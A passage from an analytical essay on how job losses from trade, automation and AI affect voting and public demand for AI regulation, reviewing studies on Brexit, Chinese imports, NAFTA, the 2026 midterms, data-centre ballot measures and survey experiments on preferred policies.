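Many critics think these votes are about immigration, identity or status, and that job losses matter much less. The Brexit survey seems to support them. When Colantone and Stanig account for attitudes to immigration, those attitudes predict a Leave vote very well and the import shock adds almost nothing to the prediction.

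However, adjusting for attitudes makes sense only if the import shock didn't cause them. Suppose a factory closes, people in the town become hostile to immigrants, and they vote Leave for that reason. Comparing only people with the same attitudes would remove the whole effect of the closure. Colantone and Stanig show that attitudes to immigration were harsher in regions with a larger import shock, but were not clearly related to the number of immigrants in a region. Regions with more immigrants were, if anything, more likely to vote Remain.

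That makes a purely cultural explanation harder to defend, but a single survey can't show whether the hostility came before or after the factories closed. Towns built around textile mills may always have been more suspicious of outsiders, for reasons the adjustments don't account for.

Anelli and colleagues still found a link between robots and support for the radical right after accounting for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalisation. They also found that these influences interact with automation, so it may not be possible to split the effect into separate economic and cultural shares. Autor and colleagues call their own evidence strong but not definitive, and point out that the parties in Congress have been moving apart since the late 1970s, more than 20 years before the surge in Chinese imports.

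Job losses therefore appear to be one of several causes, shifting the vote by perhaps one or two points in an exposed place. That can decide a close election, but it doesn't explain most of the difference in votes between places. If AI displaces people on a similar scale, its effect on votes will be hard to see in national results.

### AI and the vote

The most direct American evidence suggests that AI has so far helped the party in power by creating jobs. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) used millions of job adverts from the labour-market firm Lightcast. For each occupation in a county, they calculated how much the share of adverts listing AI skills had grown, and weighted this by the occupation's share of local jobs. They compared how 2,715 counties voted in 2020 and 2024. Where this measure was one standard deviation higher, or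 about one extra AI advert in every thousand, the Democratic vote share rose by 3.4 points relative to other counties.

Antoniades and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The first is economic voting, in which moderate voters credited the Democratic president, Joe Biden, where AI brought investment and hiring. The effect was about five points in counties where Republicans had won more than 70% of the vote. Moderates in places with more AI hiring were less likely to be unemployed and thought better of the economy. The second is a change in who lives in a county. AI jobs attract graduates, who lean Democratic, and the share of graduates grew in counties that already favoured Democrats, where the effect was about two points.

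A placebo test on the 2016 and 2020 elections, held before companies had widely adopted AI, showed no comparable effect. The analysis also adjusted for imports, robots, the pandemic and other local conditions.

Even so, the estimate is suspiciously large. It implies that one more AI job advert in a thousand moved three times as many votes as the difference in Chinese imports between a lightly exposed county and a heavily exposed one. The adverts seem more likely to identify counties that were thriving anyway. The formula makes this problem worse because Antoniades and colleagues multiply local job shares by the change in the county's own adverts, whereas the trade studies multiply them by a national change, which local conditions can hardly influence. A county whose software firms were growing for some other reason would score highly and also have contented voters.

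If local AI booms change votes through the economy, they should help whichever party holds the presidency. With a Republican in the White House, they should help Republicans in 2028, while the arrival of graduates should go on helping Democrats. According to *Winners and Losers in International Trade*, American presidents' parties lose votes as imports rise and gain votes as exports rise. AI could likewise help a president in places where it creates jobs and hurt the same president in places where it eliminates them.

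AI exposure is also highest in places that vote Democratic. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, used data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude, giving twice as much weight to uses in which the model does a task with little human input. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, although Democrats won only about one county in seven nationwide. The list includes Manhattan, San Francisco and the counties around Seattle and Minneapolis. Muro and colleagues don't think AI made these places Democratic. Exposed office jobs and graduates are both found in big cities. They suggest that these counties could become the most anxious about AI if job losses come.

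AI exposure differs little between states, however. States such as Massachusetts, New York and California have exposure scores of 13% to 17%, and the least exposed states have 10% to 11%. Leicester's exposure to Chinese imports was more than 12 times that of central London. States are larger than British regions, which evens out some of the variation, but the contrast is still large. Autor and colleagues think trade affected politics so much because its damage was concentrated in particular places and groups. AI could do as much damage overall without concentrating it in particular towns, as the closure of a steelworks does. The people affected would be more likely to have an occupation and age group in common than a neighbourhood, so they would be more likely to know each other from university or work than from living nearby.

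Two European studies compare occupations instead of places, and their findings conflict. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* uses the European Social Survey in 26 countries and measures exposure by how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI patents describe. People in more exposed occupations were more likely to support radical-right parties, apparently because they blamed migration and had lost trust in politics. That would repeat, among office workers, the pattern Wu found for automation in the United States.

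*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, using observational and experimental data from Western Europe. Workers there in occupations exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. The proposed explanation is that these workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. That would give them less reason to want the state to compensate people who lose out.

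The 26-country study uses three survey waves that ran from 2016 to 2022, so nearly all the interviews took place before ChatGPT existed. The workers interviewed then can't have been reacting to the AI that people now worry about. They may have been reacting to older office software, or the patent-based score may reflect some other feature of their jobs.

Education could also explain part of the disagreement. Exposure to AI is higher in jobs that require a degree, and graduates rarely vote for the radical right. A study that compares accountants with roofers will tend to find that exposed workers avoid the radical right. A study that compares accountants with teachers, who have similar education and somewhat less exposure, could find the reverse. The two studies also cover different countries, and part of the conflict may come from how they define the parties.

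### Why exposure to AI is not the same as loss

The exposure scores in trade studies measure imports that have already arrived, such as Chinese textiles, which mostly replaced American ones. Robot studies count machines that factories have installed. Most AI scores measure how many of an occupation's tasks software could do, or how often people use software for those tasks, and neither determines whether anyone loses a job.

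Suppose AI lets 1,000 workers in an occupation do their work in 20% less time. If customers want the same amount of work as before, employers need only 800 of them. If lower prices lead customers to buy 25% more, employers need all 1,000, and if customers buy 40% more, employers need 1,120. The occupation's exposure score is the same in all three cases. The outcome depends on demand, how quickly firms reorganise and whether employers want to expand.

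In the payroll data, employment in the most exposed occupations fell among workers in their early twenties and grew among more experienced ones. Averaging the political views of everyone in an exposed occupation would combine young people who can't get hired with older colleagues who are doing well. Gallego's video experiment also combined opposite feelings, because the same demonstration of ChatGPT alarmed some workers and encouraged others. The people who lose out and those who know them could therefore react strongly even if the average effect is close to zero or favours the party in power.

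Exposure is therefore a risky stand-in for personal contact. Santa Clara County, California, the centre of Silicon Valley, is among the most exposed places in the country. Its residents may know more people who lost jobs to AI than most Americans do, but they probably also know more people who got rich from it.

Margalit had plant-by-plant records of workers who said they had lost their jobs to trade. The closest equivalent for AI would be the notices that employers must file before large layoffs, if those notices had to state whether AI was a reason. They would still miss people whom employers would have hired if not for AI.

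Researchers could partly fill that gap by applying the shift-share formula to losses instead of exposure. They would multiply each occupation's share of a county's young workers by the national shortfall of young workers in that occupation since 2022, and could use shortfalls in other countries as the instrument. If, for example, 70% of young workers in one county and 40% in another were in highly exposed occupations, and the shortfall in those occupations were 19%, the first county would be missing 13% of its young workers' jobs and the second 8%. That difference is modest, and young people are a small part of the electorate, so a comparison of counties might detect nothing even if AI were changing many votes. Comparing the parents of recent graduates in exposed fields with the parents of other graduates would give a sharper contrast, because nearly every parent hears about it when their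 child can't find work.

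## When public demand turns into political pressure

In late 2024, nearly two-thirds of people surveyed in the United States, Germany and Italy wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, yet American candidates hardly mentioned the subject in that year's campaign. Two years later, candidates and their allies ran ads about AI and technology companies in more than a hundred races, but almost no voters named AI as the reason for their vote. People can evidently want regulation for years before politicians offer it, and still base their votes on other issues once politicians do.

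Three accounts could explain the timing of political pressure for regulation. In the contact account, demand grows as more people know someone who lost a job to AI, so it should rise after job losses do. In the expectation account, people want regulation because they expect job losses, so demand can rise years before they happen. In the party account, public demand has little effect until politicians take it up and give people something to vote for.

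Public demand for AI regulation can mean support for it or its salience, the weight voters give it compared with other issues. Support can be high while salience is low, as when a voter tells a pollster that the government has done too little about AI but cares far more about the price of groceries. More than one account could therefore be right, since expectations could explain support while political parties or knowing someone who lost a job to AI could explain salience.

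The table sets out the dates for two trade shocks and for AI.

| Case | When jobs went | When opinion or votes moved | When politicians moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free trade with Mexico | From 1994 | Opponents of free trade by 1994, exposed counties from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s | A third-party campaign in 1992, then the vote in Congress in November 1993 |
| Chinese imports | From the 1990s to the late 2000s | Exposed places by 2008, with little further change by 2016 | Votes on trade bills between 1990 and 2010, a tariff war from 2018 |
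| AI | Shortfall among young workers since late 2022 | Concern jumped between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 | Ads in 136 races in 2026 |

### Voters who moved before the jobs did

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect on January 1, 1994, and half of American tariffs on Mexican goods fell to zero within a year. *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2024) compares counties by how much their 1990 employment depended on industries that the agreement left vulnerable, such as textiles and shoes.

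In a 2022 version of the paper, Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues find that employment in the most exposed quarter of counties tracked employment in the least exposed quarter until 1993, then fell about 5% to 8% behind by 2000. The exposed counties had been the most Democratic in the country, but they began to turn Republican in the mid-1990s. By the early 2000s they had moved about five points towards the Republicans relative to the least exposed counties. Votes and jobs moved together over several years, as we would expect if people were reacting to what happened to those around them.

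But some voters moved towards the Republicans before they were likely to know anyone who had lost a job to NAFTA. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, interviewed about 750 people in 1992 and again in 1994, when NAFTA had been in force for less than a year. About 26% moved towards the Republicans between the interviews. People who had said in 1992 that they wanted new limits on imports were eight percentage points more likely to move than others, even after adjusting for their views on issues such as abortion and health reform.

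Voters had heard a great deal about NAFTA, though. Ross Perot won 19% of the vote in 1992 with a campaign built around the claim that it would send jobs to Mexico. Bill Clinton then pushed it through Congress against the wishes of much of his own party, which had been the more protectionist party since the 1970s. Between the 1980s and 2005, 1992 and 1993 were the only years when all three national networks gave clearly more of their evening news than usual to trade, imports and jobs. Protectionist voters could have been reacting to the losses they expected or to what they saw as a betrayal, and the survey can't separate the two.

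The county result also weakens when Choi and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in 1990. They think this is because people without degrees were more hostile to free trade wherever they lived. If so, part of what looks like a local reaction to lost jobs was a national reaction to a political decision, and it was stronger in exposed counties because more people without degrees lived there.

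### The quiet response to China

Imports from China eventually did more damage than imports from Mexico, but they got far less attention on the evening news. Autor and colleagues estimated how Chinese imports affected elections from 2000 to 2016. The small shift towards Republican presidential candidates in exposed places was almost as large by 2008 as by 2016. This suggests that nearly all of the reaction had happened by the late 2000s, when China's export boom had largely abated. The United States took another decade to start a tariff war.

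Legislators changed their votes during the surge itself. Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), in *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks*, studied House votes from 1990 to 2010. As described earlier, members from exposed districts became more protectionist, but only on trade bills. The shocks had no effect on whether members won re-election, whether they faced a primary challenger, or which party held the seat.

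Feigenbaum and Hall interpret this to mean that members anticipated a threat to their seats, took the position their voters wanted and were re-elected as a result. If that is right, the earliest sign of pressure from job losses to AI may be a change in how a few members worried about re-election vote on AI bills.

Between 1990 and 2001, the House voted repeatedly on whether to keep normal trade relations with China, and the expected harm to members' districts had only a weak effect on their votes. *Did US Politicians Expect the China Shock?* (Bombardini, Li and Trebbi, 2023) uses those votes to estimate how much members knew about the coming losses and how much they cared. Members probably knew enough to foresee at least 55% of the variation between districts in the import shock. Yet representing a heavily affected district rather than a lightly affected one lowered a member's chance of voting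 for normal trade by only 3 to 5 percentage points, while a comparable difference in ideology changed it by 13 to 17.

Members of Congress had forecasts of job losses when they debated trade with China in 2000. Representative Bill Pascrell of New Jersey predicted a net loss of 872,000 American jobs over ten years, roughly half of the manufacturing losses that researchers now attribute to China. Bombardini and colleagues calculate that even perfect information would hardly have changed the overall result, though the pro-trade side would have lost if members had given more weight to their constituents' losses. So expecting job losses was not enough to make Congress act. Legislators voting on AI today have worse information, because an occupation's exposure to AI doesn't determine whether its workers will lose their jobs.

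Choi and colleagues suspect that exposed places reacted more clearly to NAFTA than to trade with China because politicians and the news had made NAFTA a national issue. A study cited by Bombardini and colleagues attributes the reaction to Chinese imports in the 2010s to the Republican Party's turn against trade. Both explanations support the party account. Two cases can't establish it, and they differed in other ways, but NAFTA caused the larger political fight even though trade with China eliminated more jobs.

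### How quickly demand fades

If demand for regulation came from contact with people out of work, it should fall when they find work. The best evidence comes from the people who lost the jobs. Margalit (2013) surveyed the same Americans four times between July 2007 and March 2011. Losing a job raised the probability of supporting more welfare spending by 22 to 25 percentage points. It didn't change views on unrelated subjects such as global warming, so they hadn't moved to the left on everything.

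The change was much larger among Republicans and independents than among Democrats. It also faded soon after people found another job, especially among voters on the right. A Swedish study that Margalit cites likewise found that re-employed people held much the same views as people who had never lost a job.

Although people who lost jobs became more supportive of welfare spending, national support for helping the poor and the unemployed fell among Democrats, independents and Republicans during the worst recession in decades. Margalit suggests that people were worried about budget deficits and future taxes. Unemployment rose from under 5% to about 9%, which put roughly three more adults in every hundred out of work. If each became 22 to 25 points more likely to support welfare spending, national support would rise by only about 0.7 points, so a small drop in support among everyone else was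 enough to outweigh the increase.

This does not fit the contact account well, because layoffs rose sharply, nearly everyone must have known someone affected, and demand for help still fell. The account could still be right if nearby layoffs affected people as the Danish studies suggest, since those effects were only a point or two and the national trend could easily have hidden them.

If people stop asking for help once the worker they know has a new job, demand should depend on how many people are out of work because of AI at a given time, so that is the number to measure. It equals the number laid off each month multiplied by how many months they take to find work. If AI displaces 60,000 people a month and they need five months to find another job, 300,000 are out of work at any one time. If the search takes ten months, the number doubles to 600,000 even though layoffs haven't risen. A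 slow job market could therefore increase demand for regulation without an increase in layoffs.

After people find new work, their demand for AI regulation may last longer than their demand for welfare. They no longer need unemployment benefit, but a translator who now works in a warehouse may resent AI for years. Nobody has followed people displaced by AI for long enough to find out.

### Why parties left AI alone

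Battiston and colleagues asked why parties hadn't taken up an issue on which so many people wanted action. Between October 10 and November 4, 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Respondents read a statement by a fictitious politician, except for a control group, which read none. The optimistic politician promised to promote automation and AI because they would create jobs. The pessimistic one expected fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers, and a balanced one promised some of both.

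In the control group, 64% said politicians should intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer. It did not raise their estimate of the risk to their own job, so the researchers interpret the concern as sociotropic, meaning that people were worried about society rather than themselves.

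Respondents could then choose one of three Change.org petitions, or none. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential" holds for two of the three statements. The pessimistic statement, a politician's warning about jobs, is more relevant to demand for restricting AI. It persuaded people that something should be done but had no significant effect on their willingness to sign a petition.

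Across the whole sample, 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did when they got the link at the end of the survey. That is one in 14 of those who had said yes, even though signing takes about a minute.

Battiston and colleagues give several reasons why parties held back. Parties look for issues that divide voters, but the statements brought voters closer together, since they mostly moved people who had started with the opposite view. More than half of those who signed a petition chose the balanced one. Populist parties therefore had little to gain from an extreme position. Centre-left and centre-right parties would normally offer redistribution or regulation, but the pessimistic statement raised support for those policies no more than the optimistic one did. Nobody yet knew who would gain or lose from AI, which also made it hard for parties to decide whose votes to pursue.

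Another reason, from earlier research cited in the study, is that promises to protect workers attracted fewer voters when the threat was technology than when it was offshoring or immigration.

### The 2026 midterm campaign

American parties stopped avoiding the issue in 2026. *The AI Election* (2026), a report by Tech Oversight, a campaign group that wants tighter control of technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies used "tech accountability" in paid advertising. It cites estimates of about $60 million in spending, or some $440,000 a race. It found two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Curi's *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (2026) reports that Democrats bought another $4 million of ads in the last week of the campaign to test anxiety about AI as an issue in four close House races.

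Tech Oversight has an incentive to count ads broadly, and some of those it counted have little to do with AI. One linked Nevada's governor to billionaire donors such as Elon Musk. The most common themes were the cost of living, often tied to data centres, and corruption in Washington. Others included children's safety and the use of AI to deny health insurance claims. The introduction doesn't list jobs as a theme, though some of the ads probably mentioned them.

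Fear of losing jobs to AI may mobilise people without making AI a leading political issue. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children mobilised people most, and those about human extinction least. Most of the researchers work for advocacy or campaign organisations, but they had no obvious reason to favour jobs. However, they compared AI risks with one another, whereas a candidate has to compare AI with every other subject. In their own survey of five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment.

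The campaign partly contradicts Battiston and colleagues. Agreement between the parties' voters didn't stop Democrats from using the issue. Bove (2026), in *AI is primarily a blue state problem*, reports that 53% of Republicans and 73% of independents want the government to do more to regulate AI. Such an issue can be useful because it divides a party's voters from its leaders. The ads tried to tie Republican politicians to technology companies that had given money to Donald Trump. Data centres also removed the uncertainty over who loses, because people can see the effect on their electricity bills.

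The explanation holds up better on jobs, where neither party had convinced voters that it had an answer. In an NBC News poll in March, 20% thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% thought Democrats would, according to Bove. Rothschild (2026) reports in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small lead, even though Democrats were running the ads.

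The timing doesn't fit the contact explanation well. Employers blamed AI for about 16,000 job cuts a month from January to July 2026 but fewer than 3,000 a month from August to October, so the campaign peaked during a lull in these cuts. The total number of people affected was still growing, and people may have been reacting to layoffs from the spring. But public opinion hadn't changed much. In late 2024, 66% of the control group in the three-country survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 71% of Americans did in June 2026. Politicians' behaviour changed far more than public opinion over those two years.

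Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow credits anger over data centres with influencing several important races (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). Polls suggest that AI played a much smaller role. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). About four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

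The 1% figure probably understates AI's influence, because a voter who fears losing work to software might well choose "the economy" instead. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters also put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug makers. But if the 1% is right and seven in ten of those voters chose Democrats, the party's net advantage from them would be 0.4 points. That is enough to decide only the closest races, and many of those people would have voted Democratic anyway.

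Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told Newsweek that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control. That is a broader concern than a friend's layoff.

### Votes on data centres

Voters did act on AI when the issue was local data centres. On the same day as the midterms, people voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres. The side opposing development won 40 of them, according to a count by the election site Ballotpedia, cited by Mills. The national Annenberg polls had already shown growing opposition to new local data centres.

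Data centres also bring people into contact with AI, and they are easier to oppose politically than job losses. Residents can see the building site and know which company applied to build there. They can blame the project, rightly or wrongly, for a higher electricity bill, and a vote can stop it. A worker who loses a job to AI often doesn't know the cause, the employer may be in another state, and no town votes on whether an insurer may automate its claims department.

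The results support one part of the contact account, which is that people with an ordinary, visible grievance will act on it if they have a simple way to do so, even when AI comes last among their reasons for choosing a member of Congress. The results also suggest that layoffs may have had less effect because there was no ballot measure to vote on, rather than because people had no grievance.

The votes are very weak evidence of public concern about jobs. Measures get on the ballot mostly in places where opponents have already organised, so 40 wins out of 41 don't show how the average town would vote. If anything, concern about local jobs would favour a data centre, because it brings construction work to the town, while the software it runs may displace people hundreds of miles away.

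Some voters may still have used the measures to protest against AI in general, including its effect on work. Researchers could test this by comparing precinct results from neighbourhoods at the same distance from a proposed site, with similar incomes and party loyalties. If neighbourhoods with more residents in exposed occupations voted more heavily for limits, fear for jobs was probably part of the vote. If only distance from the site mattered, the measures were about bills, noise and water, and would be poor evidence of what people will do about layoffs.

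### What should happen by 2028

The accounts lead to different predictions for the November 2028 presidential election. The share of voters who rank AI as their top issue, about 1% in Cygnal's poll, is a better test than support for regulation, which is already very high.

In surveys, 3% of workers say they have lost a job to AI since 2023. If that figure is accurate, about 5% will have lost one by November 2028 at the same pace, about 7% if the pace doubles, and about 12% if it rises fivefold. With the nine ties per person that the Axios poll implied, the contact formula gives 37%, 48% and 68% of people knowing someone who lost a job to AI, respectively, up from 24%. The share would therefore rise even if the pace of layoffs stayed the same.

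| AI layoffs until November 2028 | Demand follows contact | Demand follows expectations | Demand waits for parties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise fivefold | More voters put AI first, beginning with those who know a displaced worker | The rise is about as large among people who know nobody displaced | The rise comes only after leading candidates campaign on AI and jobs |
| Double | A slow rise, mostly in exposed occupations | Moves with forecasts and news, whatever the layoff count | Jumps during campaigns and falls back afterwards |
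| Stay at today's pace | Little change, provided displaced people find new work | Can still rise sharply if people expect worse to come | Can still rise sharply if a party makes AI jobs its main issue |

Even if knowing a displaced worker had a strong effect on people's priorities, the effect would look small in national polls. Suppose it makes someone ten points more likely to name AI as the most important issue. If layoffs rose fivefold, the share of people who know a displaced worker would grow by 44 points, which would add about four points to the national figure. To detect the effect, pollsters would have to ask in the same survey whether people know a displaced worker and how important they consider AI as an issue.

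The three explanations also predict different votes in Congress. If knowing someone who lost a job to AI drives demand, members from the districts that have lost the most jobs should be the first to vote for limits on AI at work, with the clearest change in close districts, as happened with trade. If expectations drive it, support for such bills should depend little on local losses. If parties drive it, members should divide along party lines on AI and jobs whatever is happening in their districts, and voters should come to divide the same way.

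The contact account would be seriously weakened if layoffs rose fivefold and people who knew a displaced worker were no more likely to put AI first among political issues than others of the same age and occupation. The expectation account already has a problem, since seven in ten Americans expect fewer jobs but only about 1% vote on AI. It could still explain why people say they support regulation, but if that gap persists in 2028, the account doesn't explain political pressure. The party account would fail if AI and jobs became a leading issue before any prominent candidate had campaigned on them. It would also fail if a presidential campaign centred on AI and jobs left the share who vote on AI at about 1%, as $60 million of advertising on mostly other themes apparently did in 2026.

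A fivefold rise in layoffs would make the three accounts hardest to tell apart, because contact with people who lost jobs to AI, gloomy forecasts and campaign promises would all increase together. The accounts would be easiest to tell apart if layoffs stayed at today's pace. If the issue became more salient anyway, the cause would have to be forecasts or politicians, and the order of events would help show which. The two-year forecasts in the survey by Hartley and colleagues fall due in March 2028, which makes that a convenient date to check. If most of the feared losses haven't happened by then and workers are still as afraid, their fear doesn't depend much on what has happened to the people they know.

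## Which policies people ask for

People who want the government to act on AI and jobs may have quite different policies in mind. If an insurer replaces a claims handler with AI software, for example, restriction would slow or limit the insurer's use of AI, or tax the company for replacing her. Compensation would let the insurer automate but give her benefits or retraining. Disclosure would require the insurer to report that AI was the reason she lost her job. Protection from foreign competition, through tariffs or limits on immigration, wouldn't affect the software, but Wu found that people threatened by automation often ask for it.

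Retraining is usually the most popular choice when surveys offer a list of remedies. People who feel personally threatened by technology lean more towards slowing it down. What someone believes about a friend's layoff could therefore affect which policy they want, even if it hardly changes how strongly they want the government to act.

### The cause of a layoff and the remedy people choose

In the summer of 2018, Di Tella and Rodrik showed 5,685 Americans a short newspaper-style article about a clothing factory (*Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, 2020). In most versions the factory was about to close, with 900 jobs at risk, and only the reason for the closure differed. A control group read about the factory's plans for the year, with no job losses. Everyone then chose one of three responses for the federal government: do nothing, give financial help or training to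 workers who lose their jobs, or restrict clothing imports.

| What respondents read | Share choosing import limits |
| --- | --- |
| No job losses | 9% |
| Closure because of bad management | 10% |
| Closure because of new technology | 14% |
| Closure because of lower demand | 15% |
| Production moving to France | 23% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 29% |

Reading about a closure cut the share who wanted the government to do nothing from 19% to 10%. Support for helping the workers stayed at about 70%, so nearly all of the shift was toward import limits. Ladreit's experiment couldn't detect such an effect, because everyone in it read about layoffs.

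The technology row is the closest to AI. Machines caused the factory's closure, yet the share of people who wanted to restrict imports was still five percentage points higher than in the control group. This may be partly because the list had no option to restrict the technology, so import limits were the only choice for a respondent who wanted to save the factory and not only help its workers. The share choosing import limits rose by seven to nine points among Trump supporters and among centrists who leaned towards either Trump or Hillary Clinton, but only from 7% to 8% among firm Clinton supporters.

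Bad management was the only cause that clearly raised support for helping workers, by about seven points, and it hardly raised support for import limits. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that because a tariff helps the employer as well as the staff, people see it as rewarding managers for their mistakes. People could see an AI layoff as any of these cases. Someone who thinks a friend's boss fell for a sales pitch may want help for the friend, while someone who hears that the work went to "AI and a team in Manila" may want tariffs. Replacing the word "France" with "Cambodia" added six points, more than the difference between the technology story and the story with no job losses.

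The respondents were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, with an average age of 37 and more education than the country as a whole. They answered minutes after reading, in a summer when tariffs were in the news. The ranking of the causes is probably more reliable than the percentages.

### Slowing technology down or paying the people it hurts

*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 3,100 working-age Spaniards in late 2018. It asked whether the government should speed up or slow down the adoption of new technology at work, a choice that experiment did not offer. It also asked about higher spending on unemployment benefits and public services.

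Among respondents whom the researchers hadn't first prompted to think about technology, 66% wanted it adopted faster, 29% wanted no change of pace and fewer than 5% wanted it slowed. Workers who expected technology to harm their own job prospects were much more open to slowing it, but no more in favour of benefits or public services.

The most and least worried workers differed by 28 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The scale has five answers, 25 points apart, so the gap is a little more than one step, such as from "somewhat accelerate" to "neither". Many worried workers wanted less encouragement for new technology but did not want to slow it down.

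An experiment in the same survey tested whether worry causes this preference. The researchers asked a random third of respondents to think about technology in their workplace before answering the policy questions. Only this group reported how worried they were, so the researchers trained an algorithm on its answers to predict who in the control group would have been worried. Thinking about technology increased support for slowing it among people predicted to be pessimistic, but not among those predicted to be optimistic. Neither group changed its views on benefits.

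The wording put compensation at a disadvantage. The questions on benefits and public services mentioned higher taxes, but the question on technology mentioned no drawback. If respondents had read that slower adoption would mean lower wages, the worried ones might have supported it less. Gallego and colleagues suggest that aversion to taxes could be part of the explanation, since many people in routine jobs have middling incomes and expect to pay for benefits that others receive. They also think that people may prefer keeping a job to receiving money for losing it.

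Thewissen and Rueda (2019), by contrast, found that Europeans in routine occupations, which are the easiest to automate, were more likely to want the government to reduce inequality. They see this as a form of insurance, since workers who might lose their jobs want a safety net in place beforehand, especially if they have a good income to lose. Gallego and colleagues found no link between routine work and support for benefits in Spain. Much of the disagreement could arise because the European survey question doesn't mention taxes. Routine work is also a poor guide to who feels threatened, as it was only weakly related to worry about technology in Spain.

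The evidence on AI so far looks more like the Spanish result. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez sorted 6,056 Americans and Canadians by their views of AI's economic effects. A significant group thought AI harms consumers and replaces workers' skills instead of complementing them, and these people favoured policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. In the experiment by Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and others, workers alarmed by a video of ChatGPT doing their job also mainly wanted restriction. Battiston and colleagues found that people who had read a politician's pessimistic statement about AI and jobs were clearly more supportive of taxing robots than those who had read an optimistic one, but not clearly more supportive of redistribution.

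Fear for one's own job seems to make people favor restrictions on AI. If knowing a displaced worker mostly makes people afraid for themselves, it should also increase support for restrictions. If it mostly makes them sorry for the worker, they would more naturally want help for the worker, and a survey with questions only about AI regulation would miss the effect.

### What happens when people hear about the gains

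A friend who was replaced will describe losing the job, but is unlikely to dwell on the benefits of automation that other people may be getting, such as cheaper products or new jobs. In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues tested whether hearing about these benefits as well changes which policies people ask for.

The experiment ran in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. One group read a news item about a manufacturer whose new technology would eliminate workers' jobs. Another read, without numbers, that the technology would eliminate some jobs and create others, and might lower prices. The last group saw tables with exact figures for prices, wages and jobs. Everyone rated how fair the company's decision was, then rated eight policies from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

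People rated automation as fairer after reading a fuller account of its effects on jobs. The average fairness rating was 3.23 after the news item, 3.37 after the exact figures and 3.68 after the vague description of gains and losses. The vague description may have raised ratings more because readers imagined larger gains than the tables of exact figures showed. In the tables in the study's research plan, *Automation and AI Research Project*, the number of low-skilled workers falls from 200,000 to 150,000 or 50,000, while the number of high-skilled workers stays at 200,000 or rises to 250,000 or 350,000. If each figure is equally likely, the tables show an average loss of 100,000 low-skilled jobs and an average gain of about 67,000 high-skilled jobs.

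Support for each of the eight policies changed by less than a tenth of a point, and the samples were large enough to detect a shift not much bigger than that. The table shows the ratings after the news item.

| Policy | Type | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining for new jobs | Compensation | 4.04 |
| Social spending on laid-off workers | Compensation | 3.66 |
| Fewer unskilled immigrants | Protection from foreigners | 3.55 |
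| Basic income | Compensation | 3.54 |
| Tax on companies that replace workers with machines | Restriction | 3.51 |
| Paying to keep displaced workers in guaranteed jobs | Compensation | 3.50 |
| Higher trade barriers | Protection from foreigners | 3.27 |
| Fewer skilled immigrants | Protection from foreigners | 3.02 |

People can evidently change their minds about whether a company behaved fairly without changing what they want from the government. Their views on immigration, tariffs and welfare probably predate the experiment by years, and one factory isn't much reason to revise them. Every average is also above the midpoint of 3. Respondents could agree with everything without giving anything up, so the ratings show what people don't mind more than what they would make sacrifices for. The retraining option sounds kind to workers and includes nothing about taxes or restrictions.

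Much the same team asked about AI itself in November 2023, in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. They randomly assigned 6,000 Americans and Canadians to read about either AI or offshoring. Each person read four of 81 scenarios combining different changes in prices and jobs, then rated possible responses. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Coming AI Backlash* (2025), retraining came first, averaging about 4 out of 5, followed by AI regulation. Social spending was third, but much less popular among Republicans. Immigration limits averaged 3.4 and trade barriers 3.2.

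Among Republicans, immigration limits were the most popular response, averaging 4.0. Trade barriers averaged 3.5, about the same as retraining. The article also puts retraining first in every party, which doesn't fit these averages. Republicans still favour limiting immigration, a familiar but misdirected remedy, even when the scenario names AI as the cause. The article argues that the limits would also backfire, because fewer immigrants would make labour more expensive and give employers another reason to automate.

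### Rules for AI at work

In a larger survey, what happened to jobs did change how much regulation people wanted. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, report on a survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Poland and South Korea. The article dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024–2025 in another. Both dates precede most of the recent debate about AI.

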